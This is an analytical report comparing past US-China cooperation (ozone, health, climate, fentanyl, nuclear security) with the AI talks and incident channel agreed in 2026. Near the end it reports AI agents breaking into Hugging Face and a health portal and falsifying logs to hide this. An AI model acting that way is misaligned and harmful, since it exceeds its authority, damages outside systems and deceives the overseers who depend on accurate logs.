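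It is unclear whether either government has ever cited one of these reports as its reason for acting on AI. China's vote for the UN panel is weak evidence that it will. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, stressed these countries' right to a fair part in deciding how the world governs AI. China could want that role whatever the panel finds.

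Neither AI body does what the ozone technology panel does. An equivalent for AI would have to assess specific safeguards, such as a test that a company runs before releasing a model, and tell governments how well each one works, how soon companies could adopt it and what it would cost them.

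## Which conditions separate cooperation that lasted from cooperation that lapsed?

No single condition separates cooperation that lasted from cooperation that lapsed. Ozone cooperation lasted longest and had the most advantages: a common fund, affordable substitutes, measurements that no government could block, and no military use. But each of these advantages was also present, at least in part, in some cooperation that lapsed. Shared scientific findings don't explain the difference either, since both governments approved the same climate assessments before the United States left the panel that produced them.

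### The seven cases side by side

The table lists eight conditions that might make cooperation last, with the four tests of durability below them. A substitute is something that can replace the dangerous product or activity at a bearable cost. A dash means there was nothing to replace.

| | Ozone | Terrorism | Epidemics | Financial crisis | Nuclear security | Climate | Fentanyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
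| Similar harm to both countries | partly | partly | yes | at first | partly | yes | no |
| Domestic co-benefit for China | some | yes | yes | yes | some | yes | little |
| Side payment to China | money | ETIM listing | training | IMF votes, late | training | little | sanctions and tariff relief |
| Available substitute | yes | – | – | – | for reactor fuel | increasingly | no |
| Independent verification | yes | no | no | partly | for reactors | partly | no |
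| Form | multilateral | both | both | both | both | both | mostly bilateral |
| Military relevance | none | high | low | low | high | low | none |
| Relations when it began | poor | improving | good | good | fair | fair | poor |
| **Test:** changed behaviour | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly | partly | partly |
| **Test:** survived a new US administration | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | partly |
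| **Test:** survived a crisis in relations | yes | no | no | no | partly | partly | no |
| **Test:** outlasted the reward | untested | partly | partly | yes | yes | China only | partly |

Only ozone cooperation passes three tests outright. Its result on the fourth is unknown because its fund is still paying out. Nuclear security comes next, mainly because of the reactor conversions in Ghana and Nigeria.

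Both governments recognised all seven dangers, so recognition cannot explain why only some of the cooperation lasted. Whether a danger hurt both countries equally explains little more. Epidemics and the 2008 financial crisis hurt both badly, but joint work on them lapsed. China rewrote its drug laws even though fentanyl kills far more Americans than Chinese.

China gained at home from fighting epidemics and from building wind and solar power, and it continued both after the joint work stopped. A domestic gain is therefore a good sign that China will keep doing something, but not that it will keep doing it with the United States.

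China also received incentives to cooperate on both ozone, where cooperation lasted, and fentanyl, where it lapsed. The ozone money came from many countries under standing rules, whereas each fentanyl deal depended on what the American president at the time would offer.

Good relations at the start made little difference to whether cooperation lasted. China joined the ozone treaty when relations were still poor after Tiananmen, and that cooperation lasted, while the health and financial work began in friendlier times and lapsed. Choosing a subject with little military use was not enough either. Epidemics, climate and fentanyl all fit that description, as ozone did, but cooperation on them lapsed.

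Substitutes, verification and a multilateral form look more promising. The ozone treaty and the reactor conversions had all three, and both did well. Climate cooperation also had all three to some degree, but Washington has left the Paris Agreement twice. The combination may help a good deal, but only two examples support this.

### Differences within a single case

Some of the best evidence comes from comparing two efforts against the same nuclear threat. The exchanges between weapons laboratories were bilateral and close to military secrets, and they collapsed after one spying scandal. The reactor conversions ran through the IAEA, involved few secrets and went ahead during a trade war. In counterterrorism, Washington removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM) from its own list with a single order in 2020, but it could not act alone to remove the group from the UN list, where it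 remained.

Cooperation tended to last when someone had to take a deliberate step to end it. China's ozone obligations continue unless it leaves the treaty and faces trade limits, and its 2019 fentanyl rule stands until China repeals it. The 2005 health agreement, however, ended because the two sides did not renew it, and the economic dialogue ended because officials stopped meeting. The Paris Agreement is the main exception, since leaving it required formal notice, but the notice period only delayed Trump's exit.

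### What China suspended in August 2022

Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022 is a good test of issue linkage, because China's grievance had nothing to do with most of what it suspended. On 28 July Biden and Xi had discussed climate change, health security and counternarcotics as possible areas of cooperation, according to Glaser (2022), in *US-China Relations Sink Further Amid Another Taiwan Strait Crisis*. Eight days later China stopped work on climate and narcotics. Its full list, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), has eight items:

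| Channel | China's action | Restored | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | suspended | leaders agreed to reopen them, November 2022 | 3 months |
| Defence policy talks | cancelled | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Counternarcotics | suspended | working group launched 30 January 2024 | nearly 18 months |
| Maritime safety talks | cancelled | 3–4 April 2024 | 20 months |
| Return of illegal immigrants | suspended | first half of 2024 | under 2 years |
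| Talks between theatre commanders | cancelled | 9 September 2024 | 25 months |
| Work against transnational crime | suspended | some cases by September 2024 | unclear |
| Legal assistance in criminal matters | suspended | no clear date | unclear |

Biden and Xi agreed to reopen the climate talks when they met in Bali (*The Bali Summit*, 2023), but most other channels had to wait until they met in California a year later. The defence policy talks then resumed (Shattuck, *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan*, 2026), and the two countries launched a counternarcotics working group (White House, *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Inaugural Meeting*, 2024). The maritime meeting in Honolulu was the first since December 2021 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024). The American commander in the region did not speak to his Chinese counterpart until September 2024,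 in a call that U.S. Indo-Pacific Command described as a result of the California summit.

The dates for migration and crime are less exact. ABC News' *US deports 116 Chinese migrants in first 'large' flight in 5 years* reported that cooperation on migration had resumed earlier in 2024. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to maintain communication on law enforcement* (2024), China's police minister claimed results on "individual cases", so some work on crime may have restarted.

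China left trade off its list of suspensions. Three weeks later, on 26 August, it signed an agreement with the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). PCAOB (2022) called the deal a first step towards full inspections of accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Chinese companies needed the deal. Glaser notes that without one, more than 250 of them, worth $1.3 trillion, might have had to leave American stock exchanges.

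China seems to have suspended cooperation where the United States wanted its help and continued it where stopping would have hurt China itself. Shattuck argues much the same, noting that climate and fentanyl were priorities for Biden. The size of the danger does not appear to have protected cooperation on either issue. When one government cares much more than the other about a shared threat, the other can be tempted to use cooperation on it as leverage in other disputes.

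It is hard to see what the suspensions achieved on Taiwan. Two senators and two state governors travelled there before the end of August. The next Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California instead of Taipei. But Chinese officials and analysts interviewed for *The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Scobell, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of an American and a Chinese institute, credit the military exercises around the island for that.

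On drugs, the suspensions did win China a concession. Washington lifted its sanctions on China's forensic institute, which Brookings says China had long wanted it to do.

The Chinese team in the same project concluded that Beijing has never accepted the American idea of competing on some matters while cooperating on others. On that view, the suspensions were normal policy and China would suspend cooperation again.

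The United States has used linkage too. Richard Nixon threatened to cancel a summit with the Soviet Union over its support for North Vietnam. Bill Clinton tied China's trade status to human rights in 1993 and dropped the condition the next year. After China's military exercises in 2022, Biden's officials became more wary of cutting tariffs for fear of looking weak.

### What American elections undid

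American reversals have followed a different pattern, with most of the damage coming after a new president took office:

- After 2000: the Kyoto Protocol.
- After 2016: the Paris Agreement, the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the Iran nuclear deal, the health agreement and most of the CDC's posts in Beijing.
- After 2024: the Paris Agreement again, membership of the WHO and the IPCC, and the economic and financial working groups with China.

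American elections have interrupted climate cooperation for far longer than Beijing's anger over Taiwan has. Two leaders can settle a protest over Taiwan at a summit, but Trump objected to the climate agreements themselves, and China had nothing to offer that would obviously change his mind. The 2020 election restored some of what the 2016 election had ended. Some cooperation has also survived a change of president. According to Shattuck, the defence policy and maritime talks that Biden revived have continued under Trump.

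### Jones's argument for bargaining under distrust

Jones argued in 2021 that cooperation will not make rivals less hostile, although many of its supporters hope it will. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on polio before the Cuban Missile Crisis and on smallpox after it. Later, American, Chinese and Russian warships joined efforts against Somali pirates, but the US Navy came to suspect that China was using the patrols to practise operating far from home.

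His explanation is that rivals share an interest only in avoiding catastrophe. Every government wants to avoid the worst of climate change, but a rapid end to oil and gas sales would devastate Russia's economy, so Vladimir Putin has more reason to fear climate policy than climate change. Governments can therefore agree on a general principle, such as opposing terrorism, and still compete over each particular case.

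Jones thinks keeping shared threats separate from other disputes could work for a while. But he expects domestic politics to get in the way, as when American conservatives accused John Kerry of kowtowing to China for seeking a climate partnership. He also expects other powers to resent deals made without them. He is more doubtful about joining with allies to put pressure on China, because that would require the United States to be reliable.

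He prefers to treat global threats as the superpowers treated nuclear arms, on the assumption that the other side may cheat or change its mind. The approach has four main parts:

1. Each government works out where its interests differ from the other's before talks begin.
2. Negotiators use leverage to get specific commitments, without trying to build trust.
3. Someone independent checks whether each side has kept its commitments.
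4. International bodies act as go-betweens, so that the rivals can work together without dealing directly.

For epidemics, he would ideally have the WHO monitor every country freely. As a fallback, he cites a proposal by Thomas Wright and Colin Kahl under which a large group of states could close their borders to any country that did not fully report outbreaks.

The seven cases mostly support his claim about rivalry. Relations got worse after the cooperation on terrorism, the financial crisis and climate, although nobody can say how much worse they would have been without it. The ozone fund and the IAEA's part in the reactor conversions also fit his advice on go-betweens.

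Verification would solve less than the comparison with arms control suggests, because most of the big breaks were open withdrawals, which inspectors could not have prevented. The United States left the Iran deal even though it included inspections. Verification does help against cheating, such as the secret production of CFC-11, the hidden SARS cases and perhaps China's weak enforcement against drug suppliers. Good evidence that the other side is complying may also make it harder for a government to justify leaving an agreement.

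### The case for habits and personal contacts

The opposing view is that officials who know each other and meet regularly in calm periods will handle a crisis better. Shattuck argues that steady communication between Washington and Moscow helped prevent accidents even in the tensest years of the Cold War. He wants Beijing to stop suspending such channels as punishment over Taiwan.

Several of the seven cases support this, including Paulson's call to Wang Qishan in 2008, the quick sharing of the H7N9 virus in 2013 and the secret climate talks between Stern and Xie in 2014.

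The Pelosi visit is a less encouraging case. Scobell and colleagues drew on interviews with more than a dozen Americans and a similar number of Chinese. Some of the Americans described almost daily contact between the two governments that neither made public. There was no clash, and Pelosi's pilots took a route that reduced the risk of one. But the American interviewees believed that both sides wanted to avoid escalation anyway, so the contacts may not be the reason there was no clash.

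Even a conversation between the two leaders left room for confusion. Biden reportedly told Xi on 28 July that Congress was independent and that he would not intervene in Pelosi's planned trip to Taiwan. Some Chinese interviewees still thought the two sides had agreed that she would not go. A week later the United States postponed a missile test to ease tensions, but Chinese interviewees did not recognise this as a message until much later.

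Contacts also work only if both sides use them. China never cancelled the direct lines between the defence ministers and between the chiefs of staff, but according to the South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi's Taiwan trip*, Chinese officials did not answer them. Early contact between the US and Chinese CDC directors in 2020 also did not stop Beijing from withholding information.

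Personal contacts seem to speed up cooperation that both governments already want, but there is little sign that they can keep it going once a leader decides to stop it. That is compatible with most of Jones's argument, since arms control negotiators also got to know each other well. The two views differ mainly over what to expect from a friendly period. The evidence on this is weak because contacts grow when relations are good, which makes it hard to know whether the friendships or the good relations produced the results.

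### How much seven cases can prove

Seven cases are too few to test eight conditions. If each condition were simply present or absent, there would be 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, and the table could contain at most seven.

Chance could easily produce an impressive pattern. Suppose that cooperation either lasted or lapsed in each case, and that a coin toss decided whether each condition was present. Any one condition would then match the outcome in at least six of the seven cases with a probability of 8/128, or 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the eight would match that well is

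1 − (15/16)⁸ ≈ 0.40

Even if none of the conditions mattered, there would be a 40 per cent chance of finding one that seemed to explain almost everything.

The favourable conditions also tend to occur together. Ozone cooperation had substitutes, verification, a common fund and a multilateral treaty, and no other case lacked just one of them. The record therefore cannot show which of these conditions ozone cooperation could have succeeded without.

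The marks also depend on judgement, and anyone filling in such a table already knows how each case ended. Cooperation on terrorism could be marked "partly" for surviving the crisis of 2020, since ETIM stayed on the UN list. Splitting nuclear security into laboratory exchanges and reactor conversions would turn one mixed result into a failure and a success. The idea that cooperation lasts when ending it takes a deliberate step also comes from these same cases, so it needs testing on others.

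Jones compares the historical record to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they are inclined to see. The conditions in the table may hardly have mattered. The most serious alternative explanation is that the two countries cooperated because they were not yet serious rivals. Jones's own reading of 2008 suggests this, since he notes that relations were good and that China was then profiting from the existing order. Most of the other successes also began before the rivalry hardened around 2017.

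The timing of the failures supports this. Health cooperation, the economic dialogue and joint climate work all broke down in 2017 or soon after. But Trump also first took office in 2017, so it is hard to separate the effect of the rivalry from that of the new president.

Events under Biden and in Trump's second term offer a little evidence that the White House's attitude matters separately from the state of the relationship. Under Biden, the rivalry continued, yet climate talks, drug cooperation and economic contacts all resumed for a time. Under Trump, relations with Xi have improved since late 2025, but joint work on climate has not resumed. Some cooperation also went ahead in the worst years. China accepted the Kigali Amendment in 2021 and signed the audit agreement in the same month as the Pelosi crisis. Rivalry probably explains much of why cooperation became rarer after 2017, but not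 why these agreements survived.

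## What have the two governments agreed on AI so far?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They had also affirmed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has promised to limit what its companies build. The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November, and it is unclear whether the talks planned for later that month took place.

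### From Bletchley to Beijing

When both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, they named loss of control as a danger but set up nothing between themselves.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this principle in their written summaries of the meeting. The White House added that the two leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. US and Chinese officials had first met formally to discuss AI in Switzerland in May 2024, but they apparently did not discuss decisions to use nuclear weapons there, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai.

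Donald Trump and Xi dealt mainly with trade when they met in Busan in October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and Chinese retaliation against American chip companies first among China's commitments. In return, Washington delayed for a year an export rule aimed at affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. Beijing therefore had some reason to think American technology controls were negotiable.

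At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The phrase could cover AI, but it commits neither government to anything specific. Relations were tense at the time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo in which Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies.

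### The September agreement

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen that issue. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended keeping export controls separate from such talks.

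Bessent also wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks. His examples were non-state actors and AI agents that escape control, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

Xi and Trump met at the White House four days later, and each government then published its own list of results. The seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) sets up a channel for AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, which is due to meet again in November. The American version, which The Korea Times quotes, is almost the same but calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term instead of "AI". The Chinese list doesn't include this agreement and still uses "AI".

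Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If it works, it could also help in an AI emergency, although neither government has presented it that way.

It is unclear when the dialogue began. On the day of the White House talks, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had already held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular economic and trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two weeks later, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be. The spokeswoman told him to ask the responsible department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* on the financial news site 华尔街见闻.

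### What would count as an incident?

The September texts do not define an AI incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) adds that nobody has explained what the two governments would tell each other.

Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers, although nobody told it to. This is a realistic example, since agents built with OpenAI's models entered several outside systems in 2026. For the channel to help, five things would have to happen:

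1. The company notices the break-in and tells the US government.
2. American officials decide that it is serious enough to report.
3. They reach someone in Beijing who understands the technical details and can brief China's leaders.
4. They show that nobody ordered an attack, without giving away secrets about the model or the weakness it exploited.
5. Chinese officials believe them.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents before the governments could reliably warn each other. He also thinks the channel for these warnings would need its own technical staff.

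Experts disagree about the second step. Triolo suggests that unauthorised access to websites or other online resources could be enough to require a warning. On that view, Washington would have to call Beijing even if the agent did nothing after entering the hospital's system. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts the hospital down. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A low threshold would produce many warnings, each exposing a failure by one country's companies, while a high threshold might delay the warning until after the damage.

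The fourth step may be the hardest. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. An American official could use the hotline to deny an attack quickly, but a government that had ordered one would also deny it.

### Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. His statement was more specific than anything in the September texts. Both countries would give up little by sharing these methods, as long as the methods did not reveal much about the models.

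A few days before the Shenzhen summit, people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the incident channel was not yet operational and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua, they agreed to draw up an action plan for the two countries' relationship, and Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions, but Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC the next day that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. He said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump,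 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

Those two phrases set very different limits. If a drone's software picks out a truck and fires at it, that is a military decision, but few people would call it a major military action. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. The answer would determine how much the understanding restrains either army. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, says China's military wants AI precisely so that it can decide faster than its opponents.

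VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding. Bessent's version covers much more than the 2024 statement, which is limited to nuclear weapons, but it rests on his word. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's version, the 2024 statement is the firmer agreement because both governments published it.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Neither government is known to have confirmed that it took place, and there is no public sign that the incident channel has opened since mid-November. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could put the military understanding in writing, but it is unclear whether AI is on the agenda.

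### The chip rule of 16 November

While preparing for Shenzhen, the two governments continued to compete over technology. The State Department announced on 15 November that the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

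The next day the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on advanced AI chips. Under earlier controls, Chinese companies could still use chips they could not import by renting time on them in foreign data centres. The new rule restricts that remote access and increases scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries. Trump's officials still let American companies sell China the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip, under licence, though Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of them.

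The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent's Treasury therefore helped write new limits on China's AI industry while he was leading the AI safety talks with China. He sees no contradiction, arguing that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using.

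China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, according to Global Times. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter, The Straits Times reported. China's strongest means of retaliation is probably its control of critical minerals, such as gallium and germanium, which it had restricted before. But Xi went ahead with the summit and offered to cooperate on AI risks. So far, then, Beijing has not tied AI safety talks to chip access the way it tied climate talks to Taiwan in 2022.

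### Neither country is slowing down

The agreements do not require either country to develop AI more slowly. The Straits Times reported that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails even when he agreed to the incident channel in September. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. After returning to Washington, he said the two countries could set up safeguards together, but also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times. Bessent has said that AI companies are responsible for what their agents do and can slow their research whenever they like.

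The Chinese government's position is harder to document, and its advisers' statements are not official policy. In early December, some advisers rejected a slowdown, days after the heads of the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI published essays calling for more caution. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said development mattered more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on their panel in Hong Kong, says the Chinese experts favoured working with the United States on safety. Gong's proposal would supply the domestic reports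 that Triolo thinks an incident channel needs, and China could adopt it without slowing its research.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. If both are right, a narrower gap could make Washington less willing to talk.

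### The four tests so far

No public evidence shows that these agreements have changed either government's behaviour. The clearest sign of change would be a warning sent through the channel or a safety test that one country adopted from the other.

Neither government is known to have withdrawn the 2024 nuclear statement since Biden left office. Trump's officials replaced the Geneva talks, however, with a new dialogue under a new name. That dialogue has not yet been through a change of president. It could also lapse without any decision to end it, as the economic and financial talks did, because the two sides have to arrange each meeting.

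The cooperation has survived friction but has not yet faced a serious crisis. The Shenzhen summit went ahead three days after the chip rule and soon after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Neither the rule nor the resignation was as serious as the break over Taiwan in 2022. The AI dialogue is part of the economic and trade talks, so a new tariff war could halt it even if neither government had any complaint about AI. Democrats in Congress are also signalling that they will press for stricter chip controls from January, which would further strain the relationship.

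It is too early to apply the last test, because it is not clear what reward either side expects. If China is taking part mainly to get better access to American chips, its access has so far worsened. It was still talking in late November, which is mildly encouraging, but protecting a tariff truce gave it another reason to do so.

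## How far do these precedents carry over to AI?

The precedents carry over fairly well to warnings about AI accidents and to some kinds of safety testing, but poorly to any agreement to slow AI down. Ozone, the most successful case, has little in common with AI. The other cases are mostly cautionary, and several of their lessons apply directly to the incident channel and the talks that Trump and Xi agreed to in 2026.

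### AI under the same conditions

Whether AI threatens both countries equally depends on the danger. An uncontrolled AI agent could damage either country, and so could a terrorist who used a model to design a pathogen. A cyberattack that one government carries out with AI hurts only its target. But epidemics hurt both countries, and their joint work on epidemics still lapsed, so equal harm is a weak reason to expect lasting cooperation on AI.

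AI has no real equivalent of the chemicals that replaced CFCs, and the closest thing is a model with safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that in April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that the company would not release the model to the public. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a version that blocks sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Factories that switched to the substitutes stopped using CFCs, but Anthropic still has the unrestricted model. Blocking customers' questions also doesn't stop a model from acting against its operators.

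Violations would be much harder to see than illegal CFC-11. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. Methods for checking how much computing power a developer has used were still at an early stage in 2025, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

It is also hard to think of what the United States could offer China in exchange for restraint. China has long wanted fewer limits on advanced chips, but companies use those chips to build the systems that an agreement would restrain. The ozone fund's money made CFCs less necessary, whereas chips would make it easier for China to race ahead later. Access to chips may also be losing its value as an offer. On 20 November Trump said that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling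 it none, and noted that China makes its own, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). China has even less to offer that would obviously persuade the United States to hold back.

AI fits the precedents better in that safety work can benefit each country at home. Siddiqui and colleagues found strong agreement between American and Chinese documents on the danger of unreliable systems. Both governments' documents also called for adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Companies profit from some safety work. For example, developers often have people rate a model's answers and then train it to give the kind those people prefer, which can make it both safer and more useful. Such gains give each country a reason to test and repair its own systems whatever the other does, but not a reason to slow down AI development.

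### The cost of falling behind

In the earlier model, a government acts if its total gain (b + d + s) is larger than its cost (c), and c includes any strategic losses. For AI these losses may outweigh everything else, so they need their own term, **r**, the loss of relative advantage from restraint. It covers the military and economic ground that a country expects to lose to its rival by holding back. The government now acts if

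b + d + s > c + r

The value of r is close to zero for refrigerants, because switching to a different one doesn't make a country weaker, but it could be very large for the most advanced AI.

The benefit, b, also needs a different calculation, because a disaster might never happen. Suppose an AI disaster would cost the country $10 trillion. If slowing down lowers the yearly chance of one by 0.03 percentage points, b is $3 billion a year, the same as in the pollution example. If it lowers the yearly chance by 0.5 points, b is $50 billion a year.

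| Invented figures, $ billion a year | Phase out a refrigerant | Slow AI, small feared loss | Slow AI, large feared loss | Slow AI, moderate feared loss, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own share of global benefit (b) | 3 | 3 | 50 | 15 |
| Domestic co-benefit (d) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Side payment (s) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total gain | 11 | 11 | 58 | 23 |
| Cost (c) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lost relative advantage (r) | 0 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
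| Total cost | 10 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Decision | joins | refuses | slows | slows |

Although the gains and direct cost are the same in both cases, the country gives up the refrigerant but refuses to slow AI. It agrees to slow AI once it believes that doing so would lower the yearly chance of disaster by more than 0.42 percentage points, which makes b larger than $42 billion.

The last column shows what verification could do. If inspectors would catch a cheating rival within three months, the country could lose at most a quarter of a year's ground before it started racing again, so r falls from 40 to 10. A reduction of just over 0.12 points would then be enough for it to slow down. A promise without checks would not have this effect, because each country would still fear that the other was secretly pulling ahead.

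The model leaves out two things that make restraint harder. If one country slows down alone, the other may still cause the disaster, so b is smaller for a country that acts alone. More powerful AI also raises both b and r, because a system that could cause a catastrophe could probably also win a war. Growing alarm about AI therefore does not necessarily lead to restraint. Grey and Segerie (2025) make the related point in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that coordination failures can prevent action even when everyone agrees on the problem.

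A measure that slows neither country down, such as a warning channel, has an r close to zero. Most proposals that both governments have accepted so far are of this kind.

### The case against using the precedents

Unlike CFCs, which no army relied on for an advantage over its rivals, AI is a source of power as well as a danger. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, notes that the abilities people fear in criminals' hands, such as finding new ways to break into computers, are also useful to armies and spies. He expects neither government to give them up.

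The danger is also more disputed. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or escape human oversight, but American documents discussed this much more. In 2024 a Chinese draft safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft left this out. Those documents are more than two years old, and Xi has since spoken publicly about keeping AI under human control. But his remarks do not show how likely he thinks a loss of control is.

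Treaties move more slowly than AI. China joined the ozone treaty 17 years after chemists first described the danger, while Anthropic released a safeguarded version of Mythos nine weeks after announcing it. An AI agreement could copy the ozone treaty's rule that lets members use expert advice to tighten its limits without negotiating a new treaty. But negotiators would first have to agree on what to limit, and the right measure might change during the talks.

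Private companies also made CFCs and the ingredients of fentanyl, which weakens critics' further objection that companies, not governments, hold most AI systems. A government can watch a few large AI developers more easily than thousands of chemical firms. The ease of copying software is a harder problem. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of China's models are open source, so users can download and modify them, and the developer can no longer enforce the safeguards it built in.

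Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, lists most of these differences as common criticisms of the comparison. She replies that a precedent can be useful even when its solution would not transfer, because working out why it would fail is informative. That is a fair reason to study the record, but it does not support the claim that a shared fear will make the United States and China cooperate on AI.

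### What rivals have shared before

Rivals have cooperated on the safety of weapons, which is the best reply to the point about military power. The United States, for example, described its nuclear locks to the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues also cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the two superpowers worked together on ways to check nuclear agreements and so made later arms control easier.

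However, sharing a lock does not require either side to own fewer weapons, and the record on limits is less encouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could badly hurt the other. Beijing would probably see an American proposal to freeze AI at today's level much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

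The reply that both countries face common harm also has some force. Sun argues that they could come to see each other as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. The shared dangers he lists include loss of control, AI-related biological risks and terrorists' use of AI. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Kyle Chan makes a similar case from Washington, saying that both countries are potential targets and can reduce the risk without broad trust. Yet Sun also names verification and lack of trust as obstacles, and Chan doubts that either government would accept binding limits on military AI. Both are more optimistic about talking and sharing information than about restraint.

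### What the 2026 incidents changed

Until 2026, people who warned about uncontrolled AI relied mostly on laboratory tests and arguments about the future. That July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents falsified logs to hide their actions, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

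These incidents are good evidence that agents can enter systems outside their operators' control and hide that they have done so. They are weaker evidence of a lasting loss of control, since OpenAI eventually traced the Hugging Face attack and took steps to contain the agents. Neither target was in China, so Beijing learned of the danger without being harmed, but the next target could easily be Chinese.

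Trump's public position also shifted. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails. After meeting Xi in November, he said of super intelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super," and announced that the two countries would set up joint guardrails, though KJZZ reports that he gave no details. He was also under pressure from technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and these may have contributed to his change of tone. So far the shift has not led to a specific limit on either country.

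### What each proposal would reveal

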